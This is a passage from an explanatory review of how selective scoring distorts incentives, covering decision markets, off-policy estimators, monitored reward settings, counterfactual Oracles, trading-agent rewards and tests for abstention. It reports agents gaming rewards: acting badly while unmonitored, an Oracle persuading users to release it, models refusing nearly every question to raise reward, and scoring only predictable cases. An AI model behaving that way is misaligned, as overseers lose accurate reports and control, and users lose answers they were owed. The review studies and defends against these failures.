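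Random selection has much less of a downside when no choice does much harm. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a US defence research programme that wanted to know which findings from about 3,000 social science papers would hold up, but could test only about 250. In an ordinary prediction market, traders might concentrate on the studies they expected to be tested. The simplest rule Liu and colleagues suggest gives every study a 5% chance of being tested and makes bets on tested studies pay 20 times as much. Testing an unremarkable study wastes some money but does nothing worse.

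A decision maker can also score forecasts against something that the decision doesn't affect. In the 2023 design by Wang and Pfeiffer, the decision maker has some noisy evidence and pays experts to forecast what it shows. In their simulations, this evidence is positive two-thirds of the time for a good action and one-third of the time for a bad one. An expert who gives project A a 50% chance of being good and project B a 10% chance should therefore forecast a 50% chance of positive evidence for A and about 37% for B. The decision maker can use these forecasts to calculate each project's chance of being good and always choose the one with the higher chance. However, the experts' evidence must be independent of the decision maker's, and many decision makers have no evidence of their own.

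### Making advisers compete

Hudson's solution lets the decision maker always take the best-looking action, but it requires at least two advisers. Each adviser's score is the accuracy of their own forecast for the chosen action minus the average accuracy of the others' forecasts for it. When all advisers are honest, each expects a score of zero whichever action the decision maker takes, so a more predictable action gives them no advantage.

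The decision maker also needs a rule for conflicting forecasts. In Hudson's main version, the decision maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that then looks best. The table applies this rule to the two projects, with accuracy measured by the Brier loss. Each adviser is honest except where stated.

| Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 | Project taken | Adviser 1's expected score |
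|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | A | 0 |
| Puts A at 5% | Honest | A | −0.20 |
| Puts B at 60% | Honest | B | −0.25 |
| Puts A at 5% | Puts A at 5% | B | 0 |
| Honest | Puts A at 5% | A | +0.20 |

An adviser who lies while the other is honest loses. If both advisers understate A, the company takes B, but either adviser can gain 0.20 by telling the truth about A. The scores always add up to zero, so the advisers can't both gain by agreeing to lie. Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best action and every adviser forecasts it honestly. Among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

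The proof assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities, which real advisers rarely do. The advisers also have little reason to be accurate about the rejected actions, although a decision maker may want those forecasts too.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Ordinary training on past records would not reward manipulation, so Hudson let each network improve its score by influencing the decision. Networks trained this way became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all actions, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scores, accuracy and results both kept rising. In a second experiment, zero-sum training between two varied copies of a network removed manipulation the network had already learned, and worked faster than training without the incentive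 to manipulate. But the simulated decision maker chose at random, favouring better-looking actions, so these runs didn't test the guarantee for a decision maker who always takes the best one.

### Learning from a log of past choices

Websites and recommender systems log what they showed and how users responded. The logs don't include responses to anything the system could have shown but didn't, so a developer who trains a new policy on these logs has scores only for the chosen actions. If the old system chose partly at random and recorded the probability of each choice, the developer can use the same correction that decision markets use.

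For each logged case i, let x_i be the situation, a_i the action taken and p_i the probability with which the old system took it, called the propensity. If the new policy π would take the same action with probability π(a_i | x_i), the inverse-propensity estimate of its average loss is:

(1/n) Σ loss_i × π(a_i | x_i) / p_i

An action that the old system took 10% of the time and the new policy would take 50% of the time gets a weight of 5, so that it counts in the estimate as often as the new policy would take it. The estimate is right on average for any policy that the developer fixed before looking at the log, provided the old system had some chance of taking every action the policy might take. If the old system never took an action, no amount of logged data can show how good that action is.

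Training breaks the condition that the policy was fixed in advance, because it uses the log to choose the policy. Suppose a website showed each visitor one of four articles at random, so that every propensity is 0.25, and every article has a loss of 0.5 for every visitor. Every policy then has a true loss of 0.5. But a flexible policy can learn to pick, for each logged visitor, one of the three articles that the visitor did not see. All its weights are then zero, and so is its estimated loss. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, point out that whenever losses are positive, a policy that avoids every logged action gets the lowest possible estimate.

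They therefore recommend rescaling losses to run from −1 for the best outcome to 0 for the worst. A policy that avoids the logged choices then gets the worst possible estimate, 0. But a flexible policy can now make the opposite error and copy every logged choice. In the example, each article has a rescaled loss of −0.5 and every copied choice gets a weight of 4, so the estimate is −2, although the true figure is −0.5 and no outcome can score below −1.

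In propensity overfitting, training can end up simply making the weights small when losses are positive and large when they are negative, as Zenati, Bietti and colleagues (2020) explain in *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions*. Capping the weights limits how large they can get when losses are negative. Swaminathan and Joachims also penalise policies whose estimates vary a lot from case to case. If this penalty is too strong, it again becomes optimal to choose none of the logged actions, because every case then contributes zero to the estimate and there is no variation to penalise.

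### Dividing by the weights

In a second paper, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, replace the number of cases in the denominator with the sum of the weights. Writing w_i for π(a_i | x_i) / p_i, the estimate becomes:

Σ w_i × loss_i / Σ w_i

In the example with four articles, this gives 0.5 for every policy that matches at least one logged choice. Adding a constant to every loss now adds the same constant to every estimate, so it can't change which policy looks best. A policy that matches no logged choices gets no estimate, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

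Swaminathan and Joachims tested the change on multi-label classification, in which a document or image can have several correct labels. The learner saw the labels that an old system had proposed and how bad they were, but not the correct ones. Their new method, Norm-POEM, consistently outperformed POEM, their earlier method based on the ordinary estimate. According to one of the paper's reviews published by NIPS, Norm-POEM did better on every dataset and was "not far from" a model trained on the correct labels. This suggests that propensity overfitting had made POEM noticeably worse.

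The new formula is less safe than these results might suggest. Like selective risk, it divides a weighted loss by the total weight, so it can fall if the weight moves to easier cases. Suppose that half of the visitors are easy to please, with a loss of 0.1 whatever they see, and the other half have a loss of 0.7. Every policy then has a true loss of 0.4. But a policy that chooses the logged article for easy visitors and a different one for the rest gets an estimate of 0.1. Its average weight is 2, which is a warning sign because the average should be close to 1. However, if the policy chooses the logged article for only half of the easy visitors, the average weight is exactly 1 and the estimate is still 0.1. The estimate would not stay this low on a fresh log, because the policy can't know which articles the new visitors happened to see.

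For a policy fixed in advance, the self-normalised estimate is slightly biased, but the bias vanishes as the log grows and the estimate is usually less noisy. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) calls this estimate a standard tool but favours a correction that adds a term to the estimate instead of dividing by the weights.

### Rewards that the agent doesn't see

An agent that acts over many steps may see only some of its rewards. A household robot, for example, might get feedback only while its owner is at home. Researchers model this as a monitored Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process specifies the possible states and actions, how each action changes the state, and the reward for each step. The monitored version adds a monitor, which shows or hides each reward and may impose a penalty for showing it. The agent can affect the monitor, for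 instance by pressing a button or entering a room with a camera.

Recording hidden rewards as zero, the simplest way to handle them, changes the task. Suppose a delivery robot can use a corridor with a camera, where it loses 2 points per trip to delays and damage, or stairs without one, where it loses 5. With hidden rewards recorded as zero, the robot appears to lose nothing on the stairs, so it uses them and does more damage. Adding 10 points to the reward for every trip reverses the effect. The corridor then earns a visible 8 points while the stairs still appear to earn 0, so the robot chooses the corridor, and would do so even if the stairs were the better route. In an early test on a small grid, an agent trained with zeros walked across squares with a 10-point penalty while the monitor was off, and asked for monitoring only when it was about to earn a reward.

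The monitored framework instead defines the goal as the sum of all the true rewards, seen or unseen, minus any penalty for monitoring. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a supervisor who leaves the room. The task hasn't changed, because the supervisor would give the same rewards if present.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) compares ways of handling hidden rewards, using a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot earns 1 point for watering a dry plant and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. In one version, it can give up 0.2 points to see its reward for a step. The table compares the true value of each choice with its apparent value when hidden rewards count as zero.

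| Action | Monitored? | True value | Value with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water a dry plant | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Water a dry plant | No | 1.0 | 0 |
| Spill water | Yes | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Spill water | No | −0.2 | 0 |

The best policy is to water the plants without using monitoring, which lowers the score. A robot trained with zeros kept using monitoring throughout. This is even worse than the table predicts, since monitoring has no benefit on steps that earn nothing. Mohammedalamen and Bowling also tried learning only from the steps with visible rewards, much as truncation masking learns only from finished responses. That robot used monitoring whenever it watered a plant. Their third method used the visible rewards to train a model that predicted the hidden ones. This robot soon stopped using monitoring and came close to the best possible score.

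An agent may have to take actions it has learned are wasteful in order to collect informative examples for its reward model. In *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) describe a corridor with a small coin near the start and a large coin at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button that carries a penalty. Many learning methods encourage exploration by assuming that anything untested is highly rewarding. In this corridor, an agent using such a method keeps taking the nearer coin without pressing the button, so it never discovers that the other coin is worth more. The best long-run policy is to take the large coin without pressing the button, but the agent has to press it during training to find that out.

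If some rewards are never visible, no method can guarantee the best policy, so Kazemipour and colleagues aim for the policy that does best when every such reward is as bad as possible. In their example, one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to something the agent can never see. The agent takes the gold, even if the third path leads to a more valuable treasure. This approach removes any incentive to choose actions because their penalties are hidden, but it also rules out good actions that nobody can check.

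A neural network may be able to predict hidden rewards from similar visible ones. When Mohammedalamen and Bowling monitored only the left half of a room, the robot watered plants correctly in both halves. They then added cacti to the unmonitored half, where watering one carried a hidden one-point penalty. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants. To make the robot more cautious, they trained 500 reward models and chose a policy that did well under the more pessimistic ones. In a test with unfamiliar plants, the cautious robot still watered ordinary plants, but it cut watering by about 80% for the type that the original robot had watered most.

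All these methods assume that the monitor either shows the true reward or hides it. An agent that can make the monitor show a false reward has a more direct way to cheat.

### Scoring cases at random

Selection causes none of these distortions if it is independent of the model's behaviour. Suppose there are N cases, and a model with parameters θ has loss ℓ_i(θ) on case i. The designer scores each case with the same probability r. Let Z_i be 1 if the designer scores case i and 0 otherwise, and define the training loss as:

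(1/rN) Σ Z_i × ℓ_i(θ)

Because Z_i is independent of what the model does, the expected value of Z_i × ℓ_i(θ) is r times the expected value of ℓ_i(θ). The r cancels, so the expected training loss equals the average loss over all N cases. This is true for every θ, so the same parameters minimise both.

The price is extra noise. If the designer draws each case separately, random selection adds a variance of:

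(1 − r)/(rN) × the average of ℓ_i(θ)²

Suppose the model from the opening example answers all 100 questions and gets 34 wrong. If the designer scores each question with probability 0.1, the estimated error rate is still 0.34 on average, but its standard deviation is about 0.17. With 10,000 questions and the same error rate, the standard deviation falls to about 0.02. A model can also overfit one fixed sample, so training code usually draws a new random batch at each step.

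Random selection also makes it safe to give unscored cases a reward of zero. If every case has a 10% chance of being scored, each action's expected reward is a tenth of its full value, so the best action stays the same, even when all the rewards are negative. Zeros caused a problem with the delivery robot because its actions affected how likely it was to be seen.

Choosing the scored cases at random does not make the selection independent of the model's answers if the model can tell in advance which cases will be scored. It can then do well on those and answer the rest however it likes without losing reward. The designer therefore has to draw the cases after the model answers, or at least hide the draw from it until then.

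### Answers that nobody reads

When people read an answer, their reactions can change the outcome used to score it. For example, a forecast that a company will do well may attract investors who make it come true. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worry about an extreme version in which an Oracle, a very capable AI built only to answer questions, writes answers that persuade its users to release it. They propose a counterfactual Oracle, which is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads.

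After the Oracle answers, a random draw decides what happens next. Usually, the Oracle gets zero reward and its episode ends, and only then do people read the answer. With a small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the true outcome, compares it with the answer and pays the Oracle accordingly. If F is the quantity in question, o is the answer and S is a proper score for estimates of an average, the reward is:

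I_E × S(F, o)

I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is the probability of an erasure times the expected score given an erasure. When an erasure happens, nobody has read the answer o, so o can't affect F. The Oracle therefore does best by reporting what F would be on average if its answer went unread. A manipulative answer gains nothing, because the Oracle earns no reward in the episodes where people see it.

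Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody read the prediction, a company earned its baseline profit. If people read it, the profit was 70% of the baseline plus 60% of the prediction. For a company with a baseline of 6, the counterfactual Oracle should predict 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. An Oracle rewarded for published predictions could instead predict 10.5, and publishing that prediction would make it exactly right. The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error fell to zero in those episodes but not on published predictions.

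That remaining error is the main objection to the design, since the Oracle describes a world in which nobody has its answer. Its answer is useful when people want to know what will happen if they do nothing, such as how much damage a flood would cause without a warning. It is much less useful for predicting what will happen after they act on the answer. If they ask whether a treatment works, someone must test the treatment after an erasure, or the automatic system will have nothing to check.

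The safety argument also assumes that the Oracle can't influence the automatic system or affect the world except through its answer, and that it cares only about its reward for the current episode. The argument assumes too that users won't respond to an erasure by asking a second Oracle the same question. If they did, the first Oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

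Erasures also have drawbacks. If 1% of answers are erased, the Oracle gets feedback on only one question in a hundred, and its users must sometimes go without an answer they urgently need. If users exempt urgent questions from erasure, the Oracle gets no feedback on those questions, so its reward does not encourage accurate answers to them.

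## Trades scored only when taken or closed

Market prices remain available for positions a trading agent still holds and for trades it turned down, so its designer can usually look up what these cases were worth. A company, by contrast, may never learn how a rejected project would have done. Many trading objectives still leave out open positions or declined trades. Some count profit only when the agent sells, some average it over completed trades, and some give a score of zero to an agent that never trades.

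### Profit booked at the sale

Suppose an agent buys ten positions. Five rise by 10 each, and it sells them. The other five fall by 30 each, and it keeps them. Its realised profit, which counts only completed sales, is +50, and it has a win rate of 100% and an average profit of 10 per closed trade. Marking the account to market, which means valuing every open position at its current price, gives 50 − 150 = −100.

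If the reward is realised profit, selling a position that is down 30 scores −30 and holding it scores 0. If training stops while the position is open, the loss never counts. Forcing a sale at the end only partly fixes this, because most reinforcement learning discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a loss of 30 lowers the agent's score by 30 if taken now but by only about 11 if taken 100 steps later. Postponed gains shrink in the same way. So if prices are as likely to rise as to fall, the agent scores best by selling winners early and losers late.

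In *Optimizing Market Making using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Patel (2018) trained a bitcoin-trading agent with a reward of this kind. Each minute, the agent could buy one bitcoin, sell all its bitcoin, or hold. Buying and holding both earned 0. A sale earned 1 if it made any profit and −1 if it made any loss.

This agent had to sell its whole holding at once, so it couldn't sell its winners and keep its losers. But it could wait until the whole holding showed a profit, and buying more made that easier. Suppose it buys one coin at 100 and the price falls to 90. If it then buys nine more, its average cost drops to 91, and selling at any price above 91 earns the full reward. It now has ten times as many coins at risk, but the penalty for even a huge loss would be only 1.

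Patel's agent built up large holdings, and in one test it sold 84 bitcoins for little profit. It rarely chose to hold. Patel suggests this may be because holding earned 0, but buying also earned 0. Patel also compares the agent with a buy-and-hold investor, but the investor's line shows what the coins would fetch at each moment, while the agent's line shows accumulated profit from sales. Patel reads the smooth rise of the agent's line as stability, but it could hide losses on unsold coins.

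*Extending Deep Reinforcement Learning Frameworks in Cryptocurrency Market Making* (Sadighian, 2020) compared seven rewards for bitcoin trading. Agents trained on eight days of data and then traded on 30 later days. Each reward had 24 runs, which varied the learning algorithm, the inputs and the way of dividing up time. The table summarises the individual results for four of the rewards.

| Reward | What it counts | Profitable runs (of 24) | Average return (%) |
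|---|---|---|---|
| Unrealised profit | Price changes on open positions, without fees | 0 | −26.4 |
| Realised profit | Profit on closed positions, after fees | 6 | −13.5 |
| Both added together | Price changes as they happen, then profit at the sale | 7 | −10.3 |
| Trade completion | Closed positions, with limits on gains and losses | 11 | −5.1 |

Agents trained on the realised-profit reward held both winning and losing positions for long periods. This fits the incentive to hold losers but not the incentive to sell winners early. The unrealised-profit reward left out fees, and agents trained on it traded so often that fees caused consistent losses.

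The trade-completion reward is 1 when a closed position gains at least 0.15%, −1 when it loses at least 0.075%, and the actual profit in between. Once a position is past the lower limit, waiting can't reduce the agent's reward any further. During the test, bitcoin fell more than 5% in under 200 seconds, and selling after such a fall earns the same −1 as selling after a fall of 0.075%. Sadighian nevertheless saw these agents close positions quickly. One of them had the best return of all 168 runs, 17.6%, compared with 16.3% for simply holding bitcoin. But because it was the best of so many runs, its return was probably partly due to luck, and the agent may do worse on new data.

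### Rewarding the change in account value

The usual repair is to reward the change in the whole account at every step. If V_t is cash plus the current value of all open positions, the reward is:

r_t = V_t − V_(t−1)

Over an episode, the intermediate values cancel, so the total is the final value minus the starting value. In the example with ten positions, the total is −100 whether the agent sells the losers or keeps them. Selling a position converts it to cash of equal value, less trading costs, so the agent can't improve its score by delaying a loss.

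None of Sadighian's rewards tests this repair exactly. The combined reward comes closest, but it counts a price change twice, as it happens and again at the sale, and fees only once.

Other researchers do use account value. The reward in *Using Reinforcement Learning in the Algorithmic Trading Problem* (2020) is the change in the portfolio's value after commission. Lazov (2023), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Trader without Offline Training*, subtracts (Δ/2)² from the change in wealth, Δ, to discourage risk. This reward peaks at a gain of 2, and a gain of more than 4 scores worse than no gain. Felizardo, Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Trading Systems*, surveyed 29 papers and found that most used returns, profit or risk-adjusted returns. At least two scored individual trades, one by the profit on each order and the other by the selling price minus the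 buying price.

The designer also has to choose the price at which to value positions. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the bid, the price at which the holder could sell immediately. If a model buys a contract for 50 cents and the bid is 48, its account falls by 2 cents at once. Valuing the contract at its purchase price would hide that loss.

Rewarding account value can still produce behaviour the designer doesn't want. A market maker continually offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference, called the spread. Spooner and Savani (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents rewarded for marked-to-market profit built up large holdings and bet on price movements. Gains and losses on these bets were probably much larger than the income from the spread, and training was unstable.

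Their solution was to subtract part of any gain on holdings but count losses in full. If the reward removes 60% of gains, holding 100 shares scores 40 when the price rises by 1 and −100 when it falls by 1. A rise followed by an equal fall leaves the account unchanged but scores −60, so the agent has a reason to keep its holdings small. In tests on ten stocks, this change raised average profit on only five but made daily results less variable on all ten. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that agents controlled their holdings much less well with a plain profit reward than with rewards that penalised holdings.

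A designer can also reward a market maker only when it trades, without using realised profit. *Market Making with Deep Reinforcement Learning from Limit Order Books* (2023) compares each transaction price with the market price at that moment. This reward equals the change in account value minus the gain or loss on existing holdings. It would not change if those holdings collapsed in value, so the full reward also penalises large inventories and losses on holdings.

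### Averages and win rates

Scoring an agent on its average profit per trade rewards it for trading rarely. Suppose an agent can make one trade with an expected profit of 50 and nineteen with an expected profit of 10 each. If it makes only the best trade, its average and its total are both 50. If it makes all twenty, its total rises to 240 but its average falls to 12. Scoring accuracy only on the questions a model answers creates the same incentive.

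A win rate also doesn't measure how much each trade gains or loses. In a prediction market, a contract typically pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. An agent that pays 95 cents each for contracts with a 94% chance of paying out wins 94% of the time and loses an average of 1 cent per contract. If it instead pays 20 cents each for contracts with a 25% chance, it wins a quarter of the time but makes an average of 5 cents per contract.

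Zhang and colleagues had six language models trade with real money on two prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, in early 2026. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi over 57 days. The table shows their results on Polymarket, where they traded for the last month. The win rate covers only positions that the model held until the market settled, not those it sold early.

| Model | Trades | Win rate (%) | Return (%) |
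|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | – | 0.00 |
| GLM-4.7 | 95 | 10.5 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 127 | 43.5 | −0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 155 | 14.3 | −1.81 |
| Grok 4.20 | 18 | 71.4 | −1.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86 | 33.3 | −2.68 |

Grok 4.20 had the highest win rate but the second-worst return. GLM-4.7 had the lowest win rate but lost the least among the models that traded.

Zhang and colleagues also report that models tended to sell winners too soon and hold losers until settlement. Economists call a similar habit in human investors the disposition effect, which Terrance Odean documented in 1998 among customers of a US discount broker. The evidence for it in these models is mixed. GLM-4.7 fits this pattern on Kalshi, where its largest win at settlement was $18 and its largest loss was $368. But only 19–32% of the models' early exits on Kalshi made a profit, so most of the positions they sold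 early were losers.

### Zero for not trading

Grok 4.1 Fast ranked first on Polymarket without making a trade. On Kalshi, where it did trade, it lost 30.8%, the largest loss of the six models. When the objective is total profit, an agent that never trades scores zero, which beats any agent that loses money.

Not trading is the right choice when no available trade has a positive expected profit. Buying a $1 contract at price c with a fee of f is profitable on average only if the event's probability is above c + f, a threshold that works like the one for answering questions. At a price of 50 cents and a fee of 1 cent, the threshold is 51%. A trader who knows no more than the market will lose the fee on average. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed historical Kalshi data and found that naive trading could do badly because of transaction costs and losses at settlement.

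Current language models may often have good reason not to trade. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) gave several models search results recorded while prediction-market questions were still open, and all the models forecast less accurately than the market. A less accurate forecaster can still profit where it has information that the price doesn't reflect, but it should be cautious about disagreeing with the market.

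An agent can also stop trading when profitable trades exist. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making*, posted in November 2026, Nand and Guney trained two market makers on a simulated stock for up to 400 episodes. One agent's training loss depended only on profit, while the other's also penalised low cash and excessive holdings. The profit-only agent repeatedly earned exactly zero, and its cumulative reward didn't change for long stretches.

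Nand and Guney think this agent had probably learned to quote prices that discouraged others from trading with it. Its typically wider spreads support this, but Nand and Guney inferred the strategy from the charts and didn't test it directly. The study is small, uses a single artificial market, and reports no repeated runs with different random seeds. If they are right, the agent may have become stuck much as language models do when they refuse every question, because when its prices attract no trades, slightly different prices usually attract none either.

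It is hard to test whether language models would learn the same behaviour from live trading. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes large-scale training on live prediction markets as infeasible, because every exploratory trade costs real money and markets take days to resolve. In its system, a language model makes the forecasts, and fixed code chooses and sizes the trades.

### Selective classification in futures markets

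*Trading via Selective Classification* (Chalkidis, 2021) tested whether a trading model does better when it can abstain. The data covered gold, copper, palladium, platinum and silver futures from 2011 to 2019, in half-hour intervals. Classifiers predicted whether the next price move would be up or down, and the selective versions held no position when their confidence was below a threshold. A second set could also predict "flat", meaning a small move, and held no position when they did.

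Each strategy had sixteen versions, combining four types of model with four sets of inputs. Abstaining raised the accuracy of every version. For the up/down classifiers, accuracy rose from 51–54% to 52–57%, at coverage of 37–63%.

Chalkidis reports Sharpe ratios, which are average profit divided by its variability, rather than percentage returns. The only trading cost described is slippage, the loss from trading at a slightly worse price than expected. The table shows results with slippage of 0.3 ticks per contract, where a tick is the smallest price step on the exchange.

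| Strategy | Coverage (%) | Profitable versions (of 16) | Best Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up/down, no abstention | 100 | 2 | 0.16 |
| Up/down, selective | 37–63 | 7 | 0.33 |
| Up/down/flat, no abstention | 100 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Up/down/flat, selective | 17–55 | 4 | 0.57 |

Abstention improved the Sharpe ratio in 13 of 16 up/down comparisons and in all 16 with a "flat" class. But much of this improvement could come simply from trading less. If a losing strategy skips half its trading periods at random, its average loss halves while its variability falls by only about 30%. Ignoring slippage, a Sharpe ratio of −0.70 would become about −0.49 without any skill in choosing when to trade.

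Random skipping wouldn't normally turn a loss into a profit, but five of the up/down versions went from a negative ratio to a positive one. Together with the higher accuracy, this suggests the selection had some value. The profits were small and depended on the assumed slippage. Even with abstention, nine of the sixteen up/down versions would have done better by never trading.

### What the skipped trades would have earned

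An evaluator can tell justified caution from a hacked objective by comparing the agent's results with the profit available on the trades it skipped. Suppose an agent takes 20 of 100 possible trades and earns 200. If the other 80 would have lost 150 in total after costs, it was right to skip them. If they would have earned 150, taking them too would have raised its total profit to 350 but lowered its average profit per trade from 10 to 3.5. An agent trained to maximize that average would therefore score higher by skipping them, even though it would earn less.

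To check whether an agent skips too many trades, the evaluator can group trades by what the agent knew beforehand, such as its predicted profit. If trades just below the agent's threshold make money on average after costs, the threshold is too high. Finding some skipped trades that turned out well isn't enough, since almost any large set contains some winners.

Comparing an agent with another in the same market can also help show whether its caution was justified. In Nand and Guney's simulation, the agent with penalties consistently earned more than the profit-only agent, which suggests that profitable trades were available and that the profit-only agent's zero earnings did not reflect justified caution. But their reward counts realised gains, so the comparison may leave out losses on stock that the more active agent still held.

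Estimates of missed profit can also be too high because they assume that every order would have gone through. In *Prediction Arena*, the exchange often rejected live orders because nobody would trade at the model's price, while simulated orders always succeeded. One newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made no trades on Kalshi during a three-day simulated test but gained 6% on Polymarket over the same days. The Polymarket gain shows that the model could find trades that looked profitable, but not that it missed any on Kalshi or could have made the same gain with real money.

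During training, designers can also score the trades that an agent skips. One system in the survey by Felizardo and colleagues rewards avoided losses and penalises missed profits. If skipping a trade that would have earned X scores −X, the best decision doesn't change, as with TIAR's reward for abstaining, but an agent no longer scores zero for skipping profitable trades.

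## How to detect selective behaviour

Some tests for selective behaviour need only evaluation logs, while the most resource-intensive ones need new training runs. All of them can produce false positives.

### Splitting a change in accuracy

As with unfinished responses, overall accuracy is coverage multiplied by accuracy on answered cases, if skipped cases count as failures. A developer who logs coverage and accuracy on answered cases alongside the score can see which of the two changed.

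In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. They based the reward on the number of citations, legal terms and words in each response, and gave nothing extra for a correct answer. The table shows the results on 320 questions outside the training set. The last row can be calculated from the other three.

| | Before training | After training |
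|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy when answering | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| +1 right, −1 wrong, 0 skipped | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Multiplying the change in each factor by the average of the other splits the fall in overall accuracy between coverage and accuracy when answering. The change in coverage contributes −0.791 × 0.607, or about −0.48, and the change in accuracy when answering contributes about +0.05, so lower coverage explains the whole fall.

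A developer watching only the ternary score in the last row would have seen it fall by 0.07 while the model stopped answering almost nine questions in ten. The score barely changed because the untrained model was close to chance, and a coin-flip answer scores 0 on average, the same as a skipped question.

Coverage can also fall for innocent reasons, such as harder questions, a grader that misses answers in an unexpected format, or questions that have no answer. *RefusalBench* (2025) reports the refusal rate on unanswerable questions separately. Scoring code can also hide a fall in coverage. *Eywa* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, reports that one benchmark's scorer could give credit for refusing an answerable question. The paper defines a second score that gives such refusals zero.

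A warning score is little use if it depends on the same features as the reward. Sahoo and Shenk tracked a score for how expert a response looked, but it depended almost entirely on length, which the reward encouraged. After training, nearly every response scored about 0.99, so the score could no longer be used to tell which responses were right.

### Whether the answers improved

In their full paper, Sahoo and Shenk call the rise in accuracy when answering weak evidence that the model kept its ability and chose its questions well. In an earlier abstract, they had taken it to show that the collapse was strategic. The trained model answered only about 35 questions and got 23 right. The 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 79%, which includes both the old accuracy and the 50% expected from a coin flip. A model with unchanged accuracy would do at least this well about 15% of the time. On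 a separate set of 84 questions, accuracy when answering fell from 54% to 20%, but the trained model answered only five of them and got one right.

The answered questions also came from a different mix of tasks, with four of the 16 tasks supplying 28 of the 35 answers. Weighting the untrained model's accuracy on each task by the new mix gives about 0.585, so the mix alone accounts for roughly three of the ten points.

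An evaluator can remove the selection effect by comparing the accuracy of a model's original and later answers to the same questions. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) uses this check for models that may abstain from medical decisions. It compares the accuracy of the answers that remain after abstentions with that of each model's original answers to those questions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, derive an exact formula for separating better answers from better skipping. If the original model had an error rate of r₀ on all questions and the new one has coverage c, the new error rate on answered questions is:

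r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

G_ans is the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of skipped questions that the original model got wrong. In the 100-question example, skipping the 40 hard questions gives an improvement of 0.34/0.6 − 0 − (0.4/0.6) × 0.7 = 0.10. Since G_ans is zero, all of it comes from skipping.

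Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to models trained with TruthRL's ternary reward. For comparison, they withheld the untrained models' least confident answers until coverage matched. Their best confidence measure was based on how much the meaning varied across several sampled answers. On average, 84.6% of the answers withheld using this measure were wrong, against 84.3% for the questions that the trained models skipped. The trained models' remaining advantage came from better answers, with an average G_ans of about 0.05. So when accuracy rises as coverage falls, some of the gain can be real learning.

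### Skipped or cut off

Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether their model learned to avoid answering or was cut off before it could answer. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, and the code limited responses to 256 tokens. Responses averaged 250 tokens over the second half of training. The reward kept rising with response length up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold.

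The paper also proves that never answering is optimal under this reward, but the proof assumes that a long response earns the same with or without an answer line. Under that assumption, the reward favours long responses over short ones, but gives the model no reason to leave the answer out of a long response unless the token limit forces a choice.

Testing the trained model with a higher length limit should help show why it leaves questions unanswered. If most responses then end with an answer, the old limit was cutting them off. If they stop well short of the new limit without answering, the model is abstaining. If they run to the new limit without answering, the cause remains unclear. In the meantime, a developer can easily log how many unanswered responses reached the old limit.

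### Bounding what the skipped cases hide

People may come to depend on answers that a model used to skip. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) gives the example of a car that hands control to a driver who isn't paying attention, where it matters what the car's software would have done if it had not been able to abstain.

Suppose a model has coverage c and accuracy a on the cases it answers. If it had to answer every case, its overall accuracy would be between ca, if every skipped answer would be wrong, and ca + (1 − c), if every skipped answer would be right. For the legal model, these bounds are 0.07 and 0.96 after training, compared with 0.50 and 0.60 before. The old range lies inside the new one, so we can't tell from these figures whether the model lost any ability.

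The gap between the bounds equals the share of cases skipped, whatever the reason, so a model that rightly declines many hopeless questions also has wide bounds.

Further assumptions can narrow the range. If the legal model would do no worse than chance on the skipped questions, the lower bound rises to 0.52. If it would do no better on them than on the questions it answered, the upper bound falls to 0.66. The second assumption is doubtful because the model almost stopped answering on the task where it had done best. The 0.66 is also based on only 35 answers.

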